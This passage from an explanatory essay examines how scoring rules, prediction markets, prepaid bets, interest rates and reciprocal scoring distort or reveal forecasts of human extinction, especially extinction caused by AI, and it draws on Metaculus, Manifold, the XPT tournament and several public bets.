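The estimate also depends on whose forecasts are counted. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that gave more weight to users with better track records. In that forecast, the Ragnarök series implied only 3.66%, and 22% of that is 0.8%. Far fewer people answer the Ragnarök questions than the direct one, and one reply to *Is it so much to ask* suggested that people interested in existential risk are more likely to answer questions about it.

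Multiplying medians can create a gap even if everyone is honest. Suppose three people estimate the chance of a catastrophe and the chance that it would kill nearly everyone. The first says 30% and 2%, the second 2% and 30%, and the third 60% and 60%. Their estimates of near-extinction are therefore 0.6%, 0.6% and 36%, with a median of 0.6%. But the median answer to each question is 30%, and multiplying the two medians gives 9%, fifteen times as much.

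The implied forecast has also fallen a long way. The table covers only the part of the series about AI.

| Date | Catastrophe by 2100 | AI is the cause | It kills 95% or more | Implied chance of near-extinction from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 30% | 37% | 68% | 7.5% |
| Early 2025 | 33% | 40% | 50% | 6.6% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 30% | 22% | 2.3% |

The first row comes from Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* and the second from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, an online comparison of forecasts. The middle figure in the last row is from Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) and may date from a slightly different month.

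Most of the fall comes from the question about whether an AI catastrophe would kill 95% of people. Only a few hundred people have answered it, and their answers vary widely. When the median in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) was 45%, the middle half of the answers ranged from 13% to 86%.

With the August 2025 figures, AI's contribution to full extinction is 22% of 2.3%, or about 0.5%. The direct question, which covers every cause, stood at 1% that November. Other dangers would add something to the 0.5%, but by then there was hardly any gap left between the two estimates for shading to explain.

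Forecasts also differ widely between questions where survivor-only scoring favours the minimum answer. In early 2025, for example, Metaculus users gave a 7% chance that humans would be extinct within five years of the first general AI system, but only a 2% chance that AI would reduce the population below 5,000. Wording can have odd effects even when answers aren't scored. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI than to the same outcomes from AI advances in general, which include loss of control.

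### Markets where "yes" can't win

Manifold is a prediction market that uses play money called mana. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so traders who cared only about mana would push the price close to zero. But in June 2026, a market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100 stood at 14% with 814 traders, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

One reason is that betting on survival also pays badly. At that price, someone certain that humanity will survive could pay 86 mana for a "no" ticket and collect 100 in 2100, a return of about 0.2% a year. Scrooge McDuck, in *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, notes that traders can earn more elsewhere, and thinks prices in these markets "trade more like opinion polls". A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets*, which invited people to bet on how AI might kill everyone, likewise called such markets "mana-weighted polls".

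Manifold's loans could strengthen the push toward zero. A loan gives a trader back some of her stake until the market resolves, so an optimist who buys "no" doesn't have to lock up all his mana until 2100. If free loans covered the whole stake, he could profit by betting against extinction at almost any price. A pessimist who buys "yes" gets no help from a loan, because she still can't win.

In practice, Manifold limits these loans. Its *New financial system* (2026) announced in January that traders could borrow up to their net worth in total, and up to 5% of it on any one market. Free daily loans continued alongside new loans at 0.03% interest a day. That compounds to more than 11% a year, so nobody would take one to earn 0.2%. One trader complained that the overall cap pushes people toward short-term markets, where they can make a profit and reuse the mana sooner.

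Loans that return the stake gradually solve only part of the problem. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* considers a trader who values mana 1% less for each day she has to wait for it. Even with a loan, she would treat a fair 100-mana bet on a coin flip as a loss of 6.6 mana.

Two Manifold markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030 come closer to a test. One settles in the usual way, but the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky designed the other to end without a result in 2027, before anyone knows the answer. Someone who buys "yes" in Yudkowsky's market can profit by selling if the price rises while everyone is alive. In early 2025, according to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, his market stood at 13% and the ordinary one at 5%.

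We would expect a gap like that if the ordinary market discouraged "yes" bets. But people who share Yudkowsky's fears may also be more likely to find his market. Its price isn't a clean measure of belief either, because traders there only have to guess what other traders will pay later.

Prices in the ordinary markets are too inconsistent to show whether traders shade their forecasts toward zero. In early 2025, traders put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 12% to 13% whether the deadline was 2060 or 2150. A commenter on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct* noticed that its price was lower than the price of extinction by AI alone, even though AI is only one possible cause of extinction. A "yes" bet can't pay out in either market, so that inconsistency must have another cause.

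At least one trader has explicitly considered whether anyone would be left to pay out a bet. On Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which stood at 5%, the trader wrote that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. The market was therefore really about the narrower and less likely case of AI killing half a billion people "without disrupting Manifold settlement". This is one person's comment, but unlike the Metaculus joke, it is a sincere example of someone answering a different question from the one asked because of how the market pays out.

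The main real-money markets, Polymarket and Kalshi, have recently faced a different objection to betting on disasters. In March 2026, Polymarket removed a market on whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon that year, after people had traded at least $650,000 on it. The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) reports that critics feared people with inside knowledge of military plans would profit. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* adds that Polymarket also took down the market's record, although many old markets remain visible.

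Kalshi offered refunds after a political backlash over a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, would be "out" following American and Israeli airstrikes, according to BingX's *Polymarket withdraws $650K nuclear detonation market* (2026). Meanwhile, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission was working on federal standards for prediction markets.

These disputes were about profiting from war and death, not about whether a winner could collect. A single nuclear detonation would probably leave most traders alive to settle their bets, so researchers could use such markets to study how people price a disaster when either side can collect. Refunds would spoil the comparison with extinction, because a trader who expects her money back if the detonation happens is making a called-off bet.

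### Low forecasts without the incentive

In the XPT, no reward for a long-run forecast depended on humanity surviving until 2100. The organisers scored those forecasts by how well participants predicted each other's answers, so they could calculate the scores soon after the tournament. If survivor-only scoring were the main reason for low extinction forecasts, we would expect higher forecasts in the XPT.

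The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and experts on nuclear weapons, biological threats, AI and other dangers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
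| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The superforecasters' 1% matches the Metaculus crowd's answer three years later. Some participants put the risk from AI at exactly zero. Survivor-only scoring rewards that answer, but nobody was offering that reward, so a forecast of zero doesn't by itself show that a forecaster was trying to raise their score.

This doesn't prove that the superforecasters were right, or even that every answer was sincere. The organisers couldn't check anyone's own estimate for 2100 against the outcome, so participants had no direct financial reason to report it honestly, though they didn't have the usual reason to lower it either. The low numbers could also come from a lack of knowledge. *Is it so much to ask* suggests that people who give very low estimates may not understand the problem of controlling advanced AI, and cites a personal account by Peter McCluskey,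 who took part as a superforecaster, as consistent with this.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. This could simply be because worried people overestimate how worried others are, even if they are no less skilled at forecasting the risk itself. Suppose most people in a group answer 1%. Someone who believes 30%, and assumes that others share some of her concern, might guess that the typical answer is 10%. She will predict the group badly even if her own estimate is correct. Karger and colleagues did find that the participants most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

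The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, later organised a smaller project to find out why people disagree so much about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of reading and discussion between a group of sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and a group of experts concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. By the end, the median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the concerned group.

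The sceptics seem to have believed their low forecasts, since nobody needs 80 hours of work to pick a low number just because it scores well. People like them would pull down the median on any platform, however it scored them.

### An experiment that could tell

To measure shading, we would need to know what forecasters believe, or at least what their evidence supports. A laboratory game could provide that. Each player watches 20 draws from an urn of black and white balls, with each ball put back before the next draw, and then states the chance that the next ball will be black. If that ball is black, the session ends and nobody can earn anything more from it. The experimenters fill the urn, so they know the true chance, say 20%.

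They would then randomly assign players to one of two groups. The first group would receive a Brier score whatever the colour of the ball, with money from outside the game funding the payment after a black ball. The second group would receive a score only if the ball is white. In the second group, players who care only about money should answer zero, and perfectly honest players should answer about 20%. Under the earlier model of a forecaster who dislikes lying, an honesty weight of 1 would produce answers of about 11%, so experimenters could also use the answers to estimate how much people value honesty.

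Players in the survivor-only group are scored only after a white ball, so they get paid less often, which might make them careless. The experimenters therefore need a third group, which they could score in a random 80% of games, regardless of colour. These players would have the same chance of being paid as the survivor-only group but no reason to lower their answers. If only the survivor-only group gave low forecasts, carelessness couldn't explain it.

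The experiment wouldn't have to be large. If answers within each group had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, around 175 players per group would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shading of 3 points. The experiment would be worth repeating with different shares of black balls in the urn, since the model predicts that people who face a higher risk will shade their answers by a smaller fraction of that risk.

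The 90 experiments that Abeler and colleagues reviewed suggest that many players would stay honest or nearly honest. But people in those experiments reported facts they knew, such as the result of a die roll. A forecast is a matter of judgement, so someone who would never lie about a die roll might persuade herself to lower her forecast from 20% to 15% without feeling that she had lied.

The platforms' data can't replace random assignment. Metaculus users and Manifold traders choose which questions to answer, and the XPT compared groups of people, not survivor-only scoring with an alternative. A laboratory game would pay within the hour, so it would probably overstate the shading produced by a promise of points in 2100. It might be a better guide to questions with a deadline next year.

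Metaculus could run a more realistic version by telling a random half of its users that a new extinction question carries no points and showing the other half the usual scoring. If the two halves gave similar answers, we could dismiss shading for points as a practical worry on that question. If the unscored half gave clearly higher answers, the difference would be an estimate of how much the points had lowered the other half's forecasts.

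## Would paying forecasters in advance restore honesty?

Nobody can reward a correct warning after extinction, but an organiser can pay forecasters in advance. Each forecaster immediately receives what her forecast would earn if humanity died out. If humanity survives, the organiser adjusts the payment so that her total equals what her forecast earns for survival.

Under the Brier score, a forecast of r earns 2r − r² if extinction happens and 1 − r² if it does not. The organiser therefore pays the extinction score, 2r − r², now and the difference, 1 − 2r, after the deadline if humanity survives. A forecaster who reports 20% gets 0.36 now and another 0.60 after the deadline. Only forecasters who report more than 50% have to give money back, because their second payment is negative. Someone who reports 90%, for example, gets 0.99 now and owes 0.80 later.

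Her expected total is

2r − r² + (1 − q)(1 − 2r)

which is highest when r equals q. The table shows the payments and the expected total for someone who believes the risk is 20%.

| Reported chance of extinction | Paid now | Paid later, if humanity survives | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 20% (her belief) | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
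| 90% | 0.99 | −0.80 | 0.35 |

She stops at 20% because raising her report further would lose her more than she gains. Each added percentage point loses her 0.02 later, which she counts as 0.016 because she gives herself an 80% chance of surviving. Going from 10% to 11% gains her 0.0179 now, which is more than 0.016, but going from 20% to 21% gains her only 0.0159.

Paying in advance doesn't contradict the earlier proof that no survivor-only payment can be strictly proper, because the first payment doesn't depend on survival. The organiser doesn't need to find out whether humanity went extinct, or pay anyone after an extinction.

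The same split works for any proper scoring rule, but some are awkward. A logarithmic score is negative, so a forecaster who reports 20% would have to pay the organiser 1.61 points now and get back 1.39 later if humanity survives. Someone who reports zero would owe an infinite amount in advance. The organiser could fix this by setting a minimum report of 0.1% and giving everyone an extra 6.9 points at the start. The Brier score needs a smaller adjustment. If the organiser adds one point to every survivor's later payment, even someone who reports 100% repays nothing, and the best report is still q.

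### What later money is worth

So far, a dollar after the deadline has counted as much as a dollar now, provided that the forecaster is alive to receive it. Suppose instead that it is worth k dollars to her today. Her best report is then

r = 1 − k(1 − q)

If k is 0.9, someone who sees no risk at all reports 10%.

| Her belief, q | Report if k = 1 | Report if k = 0.9 | Report if k = 0.5 | Report if k = 0.23 |
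|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | 11% | 51% | 77% |
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 60% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 75% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 91% | 95% | 98% |

The last column approximates a question about 2100 for forecasters who discount the future by 2% a year. Under survivor-only scoring, a long wait reduces the value of every possible reward equally, so the best report is still zero. With prepayment, waiting reduces the value of only the second payment, so forecasters who discount the future do best by reporting a higher extinction risk than they believe.

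Other things can lower k too. The forecaster may doubt that the organiser will still exist, or expect to die of old age first and have no heirs she cares about. She may expect to be much richer by then, so another dollar would matter less. If she thinks the organiser has a 10% chance of going bankrupt before paying, her report changes exactly as it would for a 10% chance of extinction.

The organiser learns only the product k(1 − q). A report of 28% could come from someone with a k of 0.9 who believes the risk is 20%, someone with a k of 0.8 who believes it is 10%, or someone with a k of 0.72 who believes it is zero.

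Paying interest on the second payment would help if everyone had the same k. With a k of 0.9, interest of about 11% over the whole period would bring the best report back to q. But at that rate, someone with a k of 0.8 who saw no risk would still report a risk of 11%.

The organiser cannot measure k separately by offering the forecaster a choice between money now and money later. If the choice is between $90 now and $100 after the deadline, for example, she can collect the $100 only if she survives, so her choice again depends on k(1 − q).

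A better approach is to estimate her impatience over a period too short for much extinction risk, then extrapolate. Suppose her choices show that she discounts next year's money by 2%, and that she values a dollar in ten years at 70 cents. At 2% a year, she would value it at 82 cents. If extinction explained the whole gap, she would believe the risk was about 15%. But she might also expect to need less money in ten years because she will have paid off her mortgage or finished raising her children.

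### Hanson's objection

The prepayment scheme works like a loan. A forecaster who reports r gets 2r − r² more now than someone who reports zero, and 2r less later if humanity survives. If she reports 20%, she borrows 0.36 and repays 0.40, and if she reports 100%, she borrows 1 and repays 2. The interest on each additional bit of borrowing rises with r, so she raises her report only until borrowing more would cost more than it is worth to her.

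Yudkowsky proposed a bet with this structure, an "apocalypse bet", in 2007. In his example, one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020 and another expects it to become worthless in 2030. The second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value after that, the first pays back two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped a market in such contracts would reveal when people expected a catastrophe, or any other event that would make ordinary wealth worthless.

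Robin Hanson objected that these bets would "just recover interest rates". Interest rates depend on both how much people prefer to have money sooner and whether they expect to be around to repay it, and Hanson thought these would be very hard to separate. In Yudkowsky's example, each ounce of gold is repaid with two ounces ten years later, which amounts to 7.2% interest a year. Someone who could borrow gold at 3% would have no reason to accept those terms, however soon she expected the end. Yudkowsky added a note to his proposal saying that Hanson had explained why it wouldn't work.

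The objection is even stronger if forecasters can borrow and save freely. Suppose the rate for both is 2% a year above inflation and the deadline is 13 years away. A dollar due then, if humanity survives, costs about 77 cents today. An optimist and a pessimist should both report 23%, because the organiser lends at a lower rate than the bank pays on savings up to that point, and the bank is the cheaper lender beyond it. The organiser would therefore learn only the interest rate, which is already public.

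In practice, people pay more interest on loans than they earn on savings, so a forecaster's beliefs can still have some effect on her report. If she can save at 2% above inflation and borrow at 8%, her best report on a ten-year question lies between 18% and 54%. Between those limits it depends on her own k(1 − q), and at either limit it depends only on the bank's interest rate.

Yudkowsky wondered whether a market of people who thought seriously about advanced AI might produce a different interest rate. It might, but the difference could come from their tastes or incomes rather than their fears.

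### The bets people have made

At least three pairs of people have made prepaid bets on the end of the world. In each case, the optimist paid first and the pessimist agreed to return twice as much, adjusted for inflation, if humanity survived. As of December 2026, none of the bets has come due. The break-even column shows the lowest probability of the end of the world at which the pessimist should find the bet worthwhile, if she cares only about money and discounts later money by 2% a year.

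| Optimist and pessimist | Paid now | Owed later | Due | Yearly cost above inflation | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% | 35% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | 21% | 46% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | At least 19% | 46% |

The first bet runs for almost 13 years. At a 2% discount rate, a dollar at the end is worth about 77 cents now, so $200 is worth $155. Yudkowsky breaks even if his chance of having to pay is 100 / 155, or about 65%, which means a 35% chance that the world ends. If he didn't discount later money, he would break even at 50%. Money that grows by 5.5% a year doubles in 13 years, so if he discounted later money by more than that, he should accept the $100 even if he saw no danger.

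The economist Bryan Caplan, the optimist in that bet, called it "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". If rates rose above that, he could double his money without betting against Yudkowsky. He thought such a rise was unlikely, but much more likely than the end of the world.

The terms specify the cause of the disaster because Yudkowsky wanted to bet on AI that nobody controls. If a person deliberately used AI to end the world, Caplan would officially win. He would have been happy for the bet to cover extinction from any cause, because he couldn't collect after any extinction. If any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface in 2030, Caplan wins.

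The bet is a poor guide to Yudkowsky's beliefs because of why he made it. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match between a computer and a human champion and one on the US presidential election, while Caplan had won all of his. Yudkowsky wanted to exploit Caplan's luck, so he asked him to bet that the world would survive. Yudkowsky said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance".

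Another bet had a narrower condition for repayment. A commenter on Caplan's announcement said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives someone building a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values. If Yudkowsky cared only about the money and discounted later money by half, he should have accepted only if he thought the chance of having to pay was at most 2%. Without discounting, the limit would be 1%. Discounting matters less here than in a two-for-one bet, where discounting by half would justify accepting even with no fear of extinction.

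In the 2024 bet, Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, agreed to pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation of Grilo's choice. Colbourn said he expected advanced AI within five years and thought it had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. He expected shares to grow by 20% over the period of the bet, so he calculated that the bet would be worthwhile if he received at least 60% of what Colbourn owed.

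They disagreed very widely about the risk of extinction, but the bet can be explained without that disagreement. Colbourn thought that €10,000 would do far more good for PauseAI in 2024 than €20,000 would at the end of 2027. His k was therefore below one half, so he should have accepted the bet even if he had seen no risk of extinction. He also hoped that his investments would more than double if humanity survived, and he wanted to show publicly that he meant what he said.

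Colbourn took the pessimistic side again in 2026. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him since Yudkowsky. He considers the new terms much better for him because he will double his money in under four years instead of nearly thirteen. He adds that people worried about AI should think the opposite, because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected.

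### Why not borrow from a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner asked how Caplan's first bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the world ends. A pessimist who wants to spend money before the end can borrow from a bank, as the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish recommend to people who think markets underestimate the danger. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance of extinction within a year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average. Borrowing would remain attractive to that person until the interest rate reached 100%.

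Borrowing from a bank may also be cheaper. At 6% interest, borrowing $100 for 13 years means repaying $213. Yudkowsky would owe Caplan $200 adjusted for inflation, which is about $276 if inflation averages 2.5%.

Colbourn's critics made the same objection to his bet with Grilo, which costs 21% a year above inflation. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because his income was small and irregular, although he had valuable assets. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but a fall in its price could force him to sell. He also said the publicity mattered. If a bettor pays 21% when a 10% loan is available, part of the price may be for publicity, and an observer who ignores this will overestimate how likely the bettor thinks extinction is.

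Caplan says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy the final years, and he thinks pessimists obviously would if they took their own view seriously. But even a sincere pessimist has reasons not to borrow much. Each extra dollar she spends now adds less to her enjoyment than the last, and if humanity survives, she will have to live on what remains after repaying the debt.

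Suppose she earns $50,000 this year and will earn the same next year if humanity survives. Suppose also that every doubling of her spending adds the same amount to her well-being. The table shows how much she should borrow to spend this year.

| Chance of extinction before next year | At no interest | At 10% interest | At 25% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1,300 | $0 | $0 |
| 20% | $5,600 | $3,000 | $0 |
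| 50% | $16,700 | $13,600 | $10,000 |
| 90% | $40,900 | $36,800 | $31,800 |

Caplan's argument is therefore a fair challenge to someone who says extinction is almost certain within a few years, but a weak one to someone who puts the risk at 5% or even 20%. That person can take the risk seriously and still find an ordinary loan too expensive.

### Can the pessimist pay, and does the money help?

Someone who pays a pessimist in advance may not be repaid even if the world survives, because a person who expects the world to end in 2030 has little reason to save for 2031. Writing on Econlib in 2012, the economist Garett Jones described a prepaid bet as an "uninsurance policy", in which the believer in doom collects the premium now and pays out only if things go well. He thought the main obstacle was the believer's "own trustworthiness" rather than the apocalypse.

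Jones suggested that for every dollar received now, the believer might promise to repay $2 in 12 years if she could offer collateral, and perhaps $4 if she couldn't. With a 2% discount rate, repaying $2 is acceptable to anyone who puts the risk above 37%, but repaying $4 is acceptable only to someone who puts it above 68%. Distrust can therefore prevent a bet between two people who disagree strongly about the risk.

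Cash collateral would solve the trust problem, but it would leave the pessimist with less to spend before the deadline. Suppose she locks $200 in an account to guarantee a $100 bet. She now has $100 to spend before the deadline, but without the bet she would have had $200. If humanity survives, the $200 goes to the optimist, so the pessimist is worse off in either case. A house works better as collateral because she can live in it while the bet runs, as with a mortgage. But Colbourn heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a private bet secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable.

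An organiser who pays forecasters can avoid this problem with the extra point described above, because no forecaster then owes anything. The forecasters have to trust the organiser instead. If they don't, k falls and their reports rise.

Another objection is that money before the end might be of little use to a pessimist. She may have only a few years to spend it and may already have most of what she wants. If she would rather save the money for a long retirement, a dollar after the deadline could be worth more to her than a dollar now. If k is 1.25 and she believes the risk of extinction is 20%, her best report is zero.

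If she plans to save the first payment until then, it is useful to her only if humanity survives, just like the second payment. She will then choose the report that leaves her with the most savings, and that choice depends on the interest rate, not on q. Prepayment can reveal something about her fear of extinction only if she has a use for extra money now. The policy bets described earlier avoid this difficulty by paying her when she expects to live longer, though they don't measure her fear of extinction directly either.

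### Do interest rates show how worried investors are?

If prepaid bets recover interest rates, then interest rates may already contain a forecast of extinction risk. Governments borrow trillions of dollars that they will repay only if humanity survives. Investors who feared extinction would be less willing to lend, so borrowers would have to offer higher rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, develop this idea using the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. In the simplest version of the theory,

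real interest rate = ρ + σg

Here ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady spending. If everyone believed there was a 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, spread evenly over the period, the yearly interest rate on a 30-year loan would rise by about three quarters of a percentage point.

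There is some evidence that people save less when they expect shorter lives. In their online essay on the same subject, Chow and colleagues cite a study in Malawi, where people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment increased their life expectancy. Among people with the gene for Huntington's disease, those who learned of it earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. A few studies found that during the Cold War, people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. But Chow and colleagues found almost no direct evidence on extinction risk and interest rates, partly because nobody knows how that risk has changed over time.

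Even if the theory is right, a high interest rate doesn't show whether people expect AI to kill them or make them rich, because either expectation gives them less reason to save and so pushes rates up. In the model from the essay, AI transforms the world within the next few decades, then either kills everyone or raises economic growth to 30% a year. With no chance of such AI, the model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8%. When Chow and colleagues included it, using a well-known forecast of when it might arrive, the rate was 5.8% if the AI was certain to be safe and 6.3% if it was certain to kill everyone. The rate depends heavily on when investors expect such AI to arrive and hardly at all on whether they expect it to be safe.

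The actual 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors didn't expect AI to transform the world soon, for better or worse. The rate had risen to about 2.95% by 24 September 2026 (Kotok, *The Scott Bessent Trade*, 2026). The ten-year rate reached 2.91% on 2 December (EconoTimes, *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%*, 2026).

If fear of extinction explained the whole increase in the 30-year rate, investors would now see about a one in three chance of extinction within 30 years that they didn't see in 2022. But with σ equal to 1, expecting growth to be 1.35 percentage points faster would raise the rate just as much. Halperin offers more ordinary explanations in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Central banks have been fighting inflation, and technology companies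 are borrowing heavily to build data centres. In March 2026, when the 30-year rate was 2.75%, he called it the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms.

Some economists doubt that expecting powerful AI should raise interest rates at all. In a model by Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. This could happen if AI enriches people who own risky assets, while those who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so want to save more. Interest rates could then stay low even if people feared extinction. Maresca had earlier found the opposite effect. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete to own wealth before AI arrives, which pushes one-year rates to between 10% and 16% without any risk of extinction.

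In other models, growth doesn't affect the interest rate but extinction risk still does. Chow and colleagues consider a world in which new products keep appearing, so people value an extra dollar just as much however rich they become. Expecting growth would then give them no reason to save less, but expecting extinction still would. The interest rate would be a better measure of how much people fear extinction in that world. But someone would first have to show that the real world is like this, and the rate would still reflect impatience, inflation policy and government borrowing.

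A more promising test is to watch how interest rates change when AI news arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term rates fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

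In a simple version of the standard theory, the fall could mean that investors became less worried about extinction, less hopeful about unlimited abundance, or less optimistic about ordinary growth. If the first two explained the whole fall, investors' combined yearly probability of extinction or unlimited abundance would have to drop by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or nearly 3 points over all 30 releases. That probability would have to start at 3% or more, which is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of only 1.6% at the end of 2022.

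Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest another explanation, that good news about AI makes government debt look safer because faster growth would bring in more tax. Andrews and Farboodi checked the price of insurance against a US government default and found no strong pattern around the releases, which is some evidence against this explanation. A further complication is that, according to Andrews and Farboodi, Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that rates fell around releases of models that companies kept private but rose around releases of models that anyone could download.

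Andrews and Farboodi also compared ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. If investors become more afraid of extinction before that date, both prices fall by the same proportion, so their ratio doesn't change. The chance of extinction cancels out, just as 1 − q did when we worked out a forecaster's best report under survivor-only scoring. The ratio did change for long-term bonds, so something besides the chance of extinction or unlimited abundance must have moved the prices, perhaps lower expected inflation. But because of the cancellation, comparing two payments due on the same date can't show how likely investors think extinction is.

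## Can forecasters be scored against other forecasts?

With prepayment, part of the reward still arrives after the deadline, so the best report depends on what later money is worth. An organiser can avoid the deadline altogether by scoring forecasters against each other. In reciprocal scoring, the organiser recruits people with strong track records, splits them at random into two teams that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. If that median is m, a Brier-style reward for a report of r is

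1 − (r − m)²

The organiser can pay this as soon as both teams have answered. A forecaster has to match m, which could be any probability, instead of an outcome that is always zero. Only an extinction in the next few days could stop the payment. Karger and colleagues note in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that teams can learn how well they predicted each other's 25-year forecasts "in days, not decades".

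Her best report is her expected value of m. If she thinks the other team is equally likely to settle on 10% or 30%, she should report 20%. The organiser therefore learns what she believes about extinction only if she expects the other team's answer, on average, to match her own estimate.

### Three forecasters and a prize for agreeing

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three imaginary forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie. Each has to say, without consulting the others, how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a prize if their answers match, and otherwise nobody does.

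An equilibrium is a set of answers in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. If all three answer 500 million, that is an equilibrium, but so is all three answering zero, which wins the same prize for less work. An extinction question would have the same problem, because zero is an easy number to agree on even when nobody's payment depends on survival.

The proposed solution is for everyone to know that at least one forecaster, say Anna, will always do the research and answer in good faith, and to expect careful researchers to reach the same answer. Anna's honesty then makes 500 million the only answer that can win, which is a good reason to choose it, but Bob still needs to expect Charlie to choose it too. If Bob and Charlie both answer zero, nobody wins, but neither can win by switching alone. Both answering zero is therefore also an equilibrium for this prize, although Karger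 and colleagues conclude that 500 million is the only one.

A single honest person has even less influence when the organiser uses team medians. Suppose two teams each have twelve members, who all believe the risk is 20%. If one member of each team reports 20% and the other eleven report zero, both medians are zero. The eleven get full marks and have no reason to change. To prevent this, at least half of one team would have to be honest. If the organiser used averages instead, one honest member per team would be enough in theory, but a few people answering 100% as a joke could distort the result.

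A mild preference for honesty works better if everyone has it. In the formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring*, forecasters want to be close to both the truth and each other. Suppose the truth gets a tenth of the weight. Someone who believes 20% and expects everyone else to answer zero would answer 2%. But if the others also believe 20% and reason the same way, she should expect them to answer 2%, and so answer 3.8% herself. Repeating this reasoning raises the answers until everyone answers 20%. Under survivor-only scoring, the same mild preference would leave her answer at about 2%.

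### The forecaster who disagrees

That result depends on everyone believing the same thing. Real forecasters disagree about extinction, and Karger and colleagues found that four months of discussion in the XPT did little to narrow their disagreement.

Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects the other team's median to be 1%. She expects to score 0.964 if she reports 20% and 1 if she reports 1%. The gain of 0.036 is slightly larger than the 0.032 she could expect from reporting zero under survivor-only scoring, and she gets it this week. If she expected a median of 50%, she would have a reason to report more than 20% instead. Reciprocal scoring rewards reports close to the expected consensus, so it encourages a pessimist to report near zero only when she thinks the consensus is near zero.

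An organiser could also ask a forecaster for her own estimate, as the XPT did, but she would earn nothing for giving it honestly. One supporter quoted in *Participate in the hybrid forecasting persuasion tournament* hoped the XPT would test reciprocal scoring.

Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters have little reason to expect bias from a team that everyone knows is accurate. But forecasters earn that reputation on questions about elections and epidemics, because no one can tell from a record of extinction forecasts whether a forecaster is accurate or just optimistic. A pessimist can respect the other team's skill on those questions and still expect it to underestimate the danger from AI.

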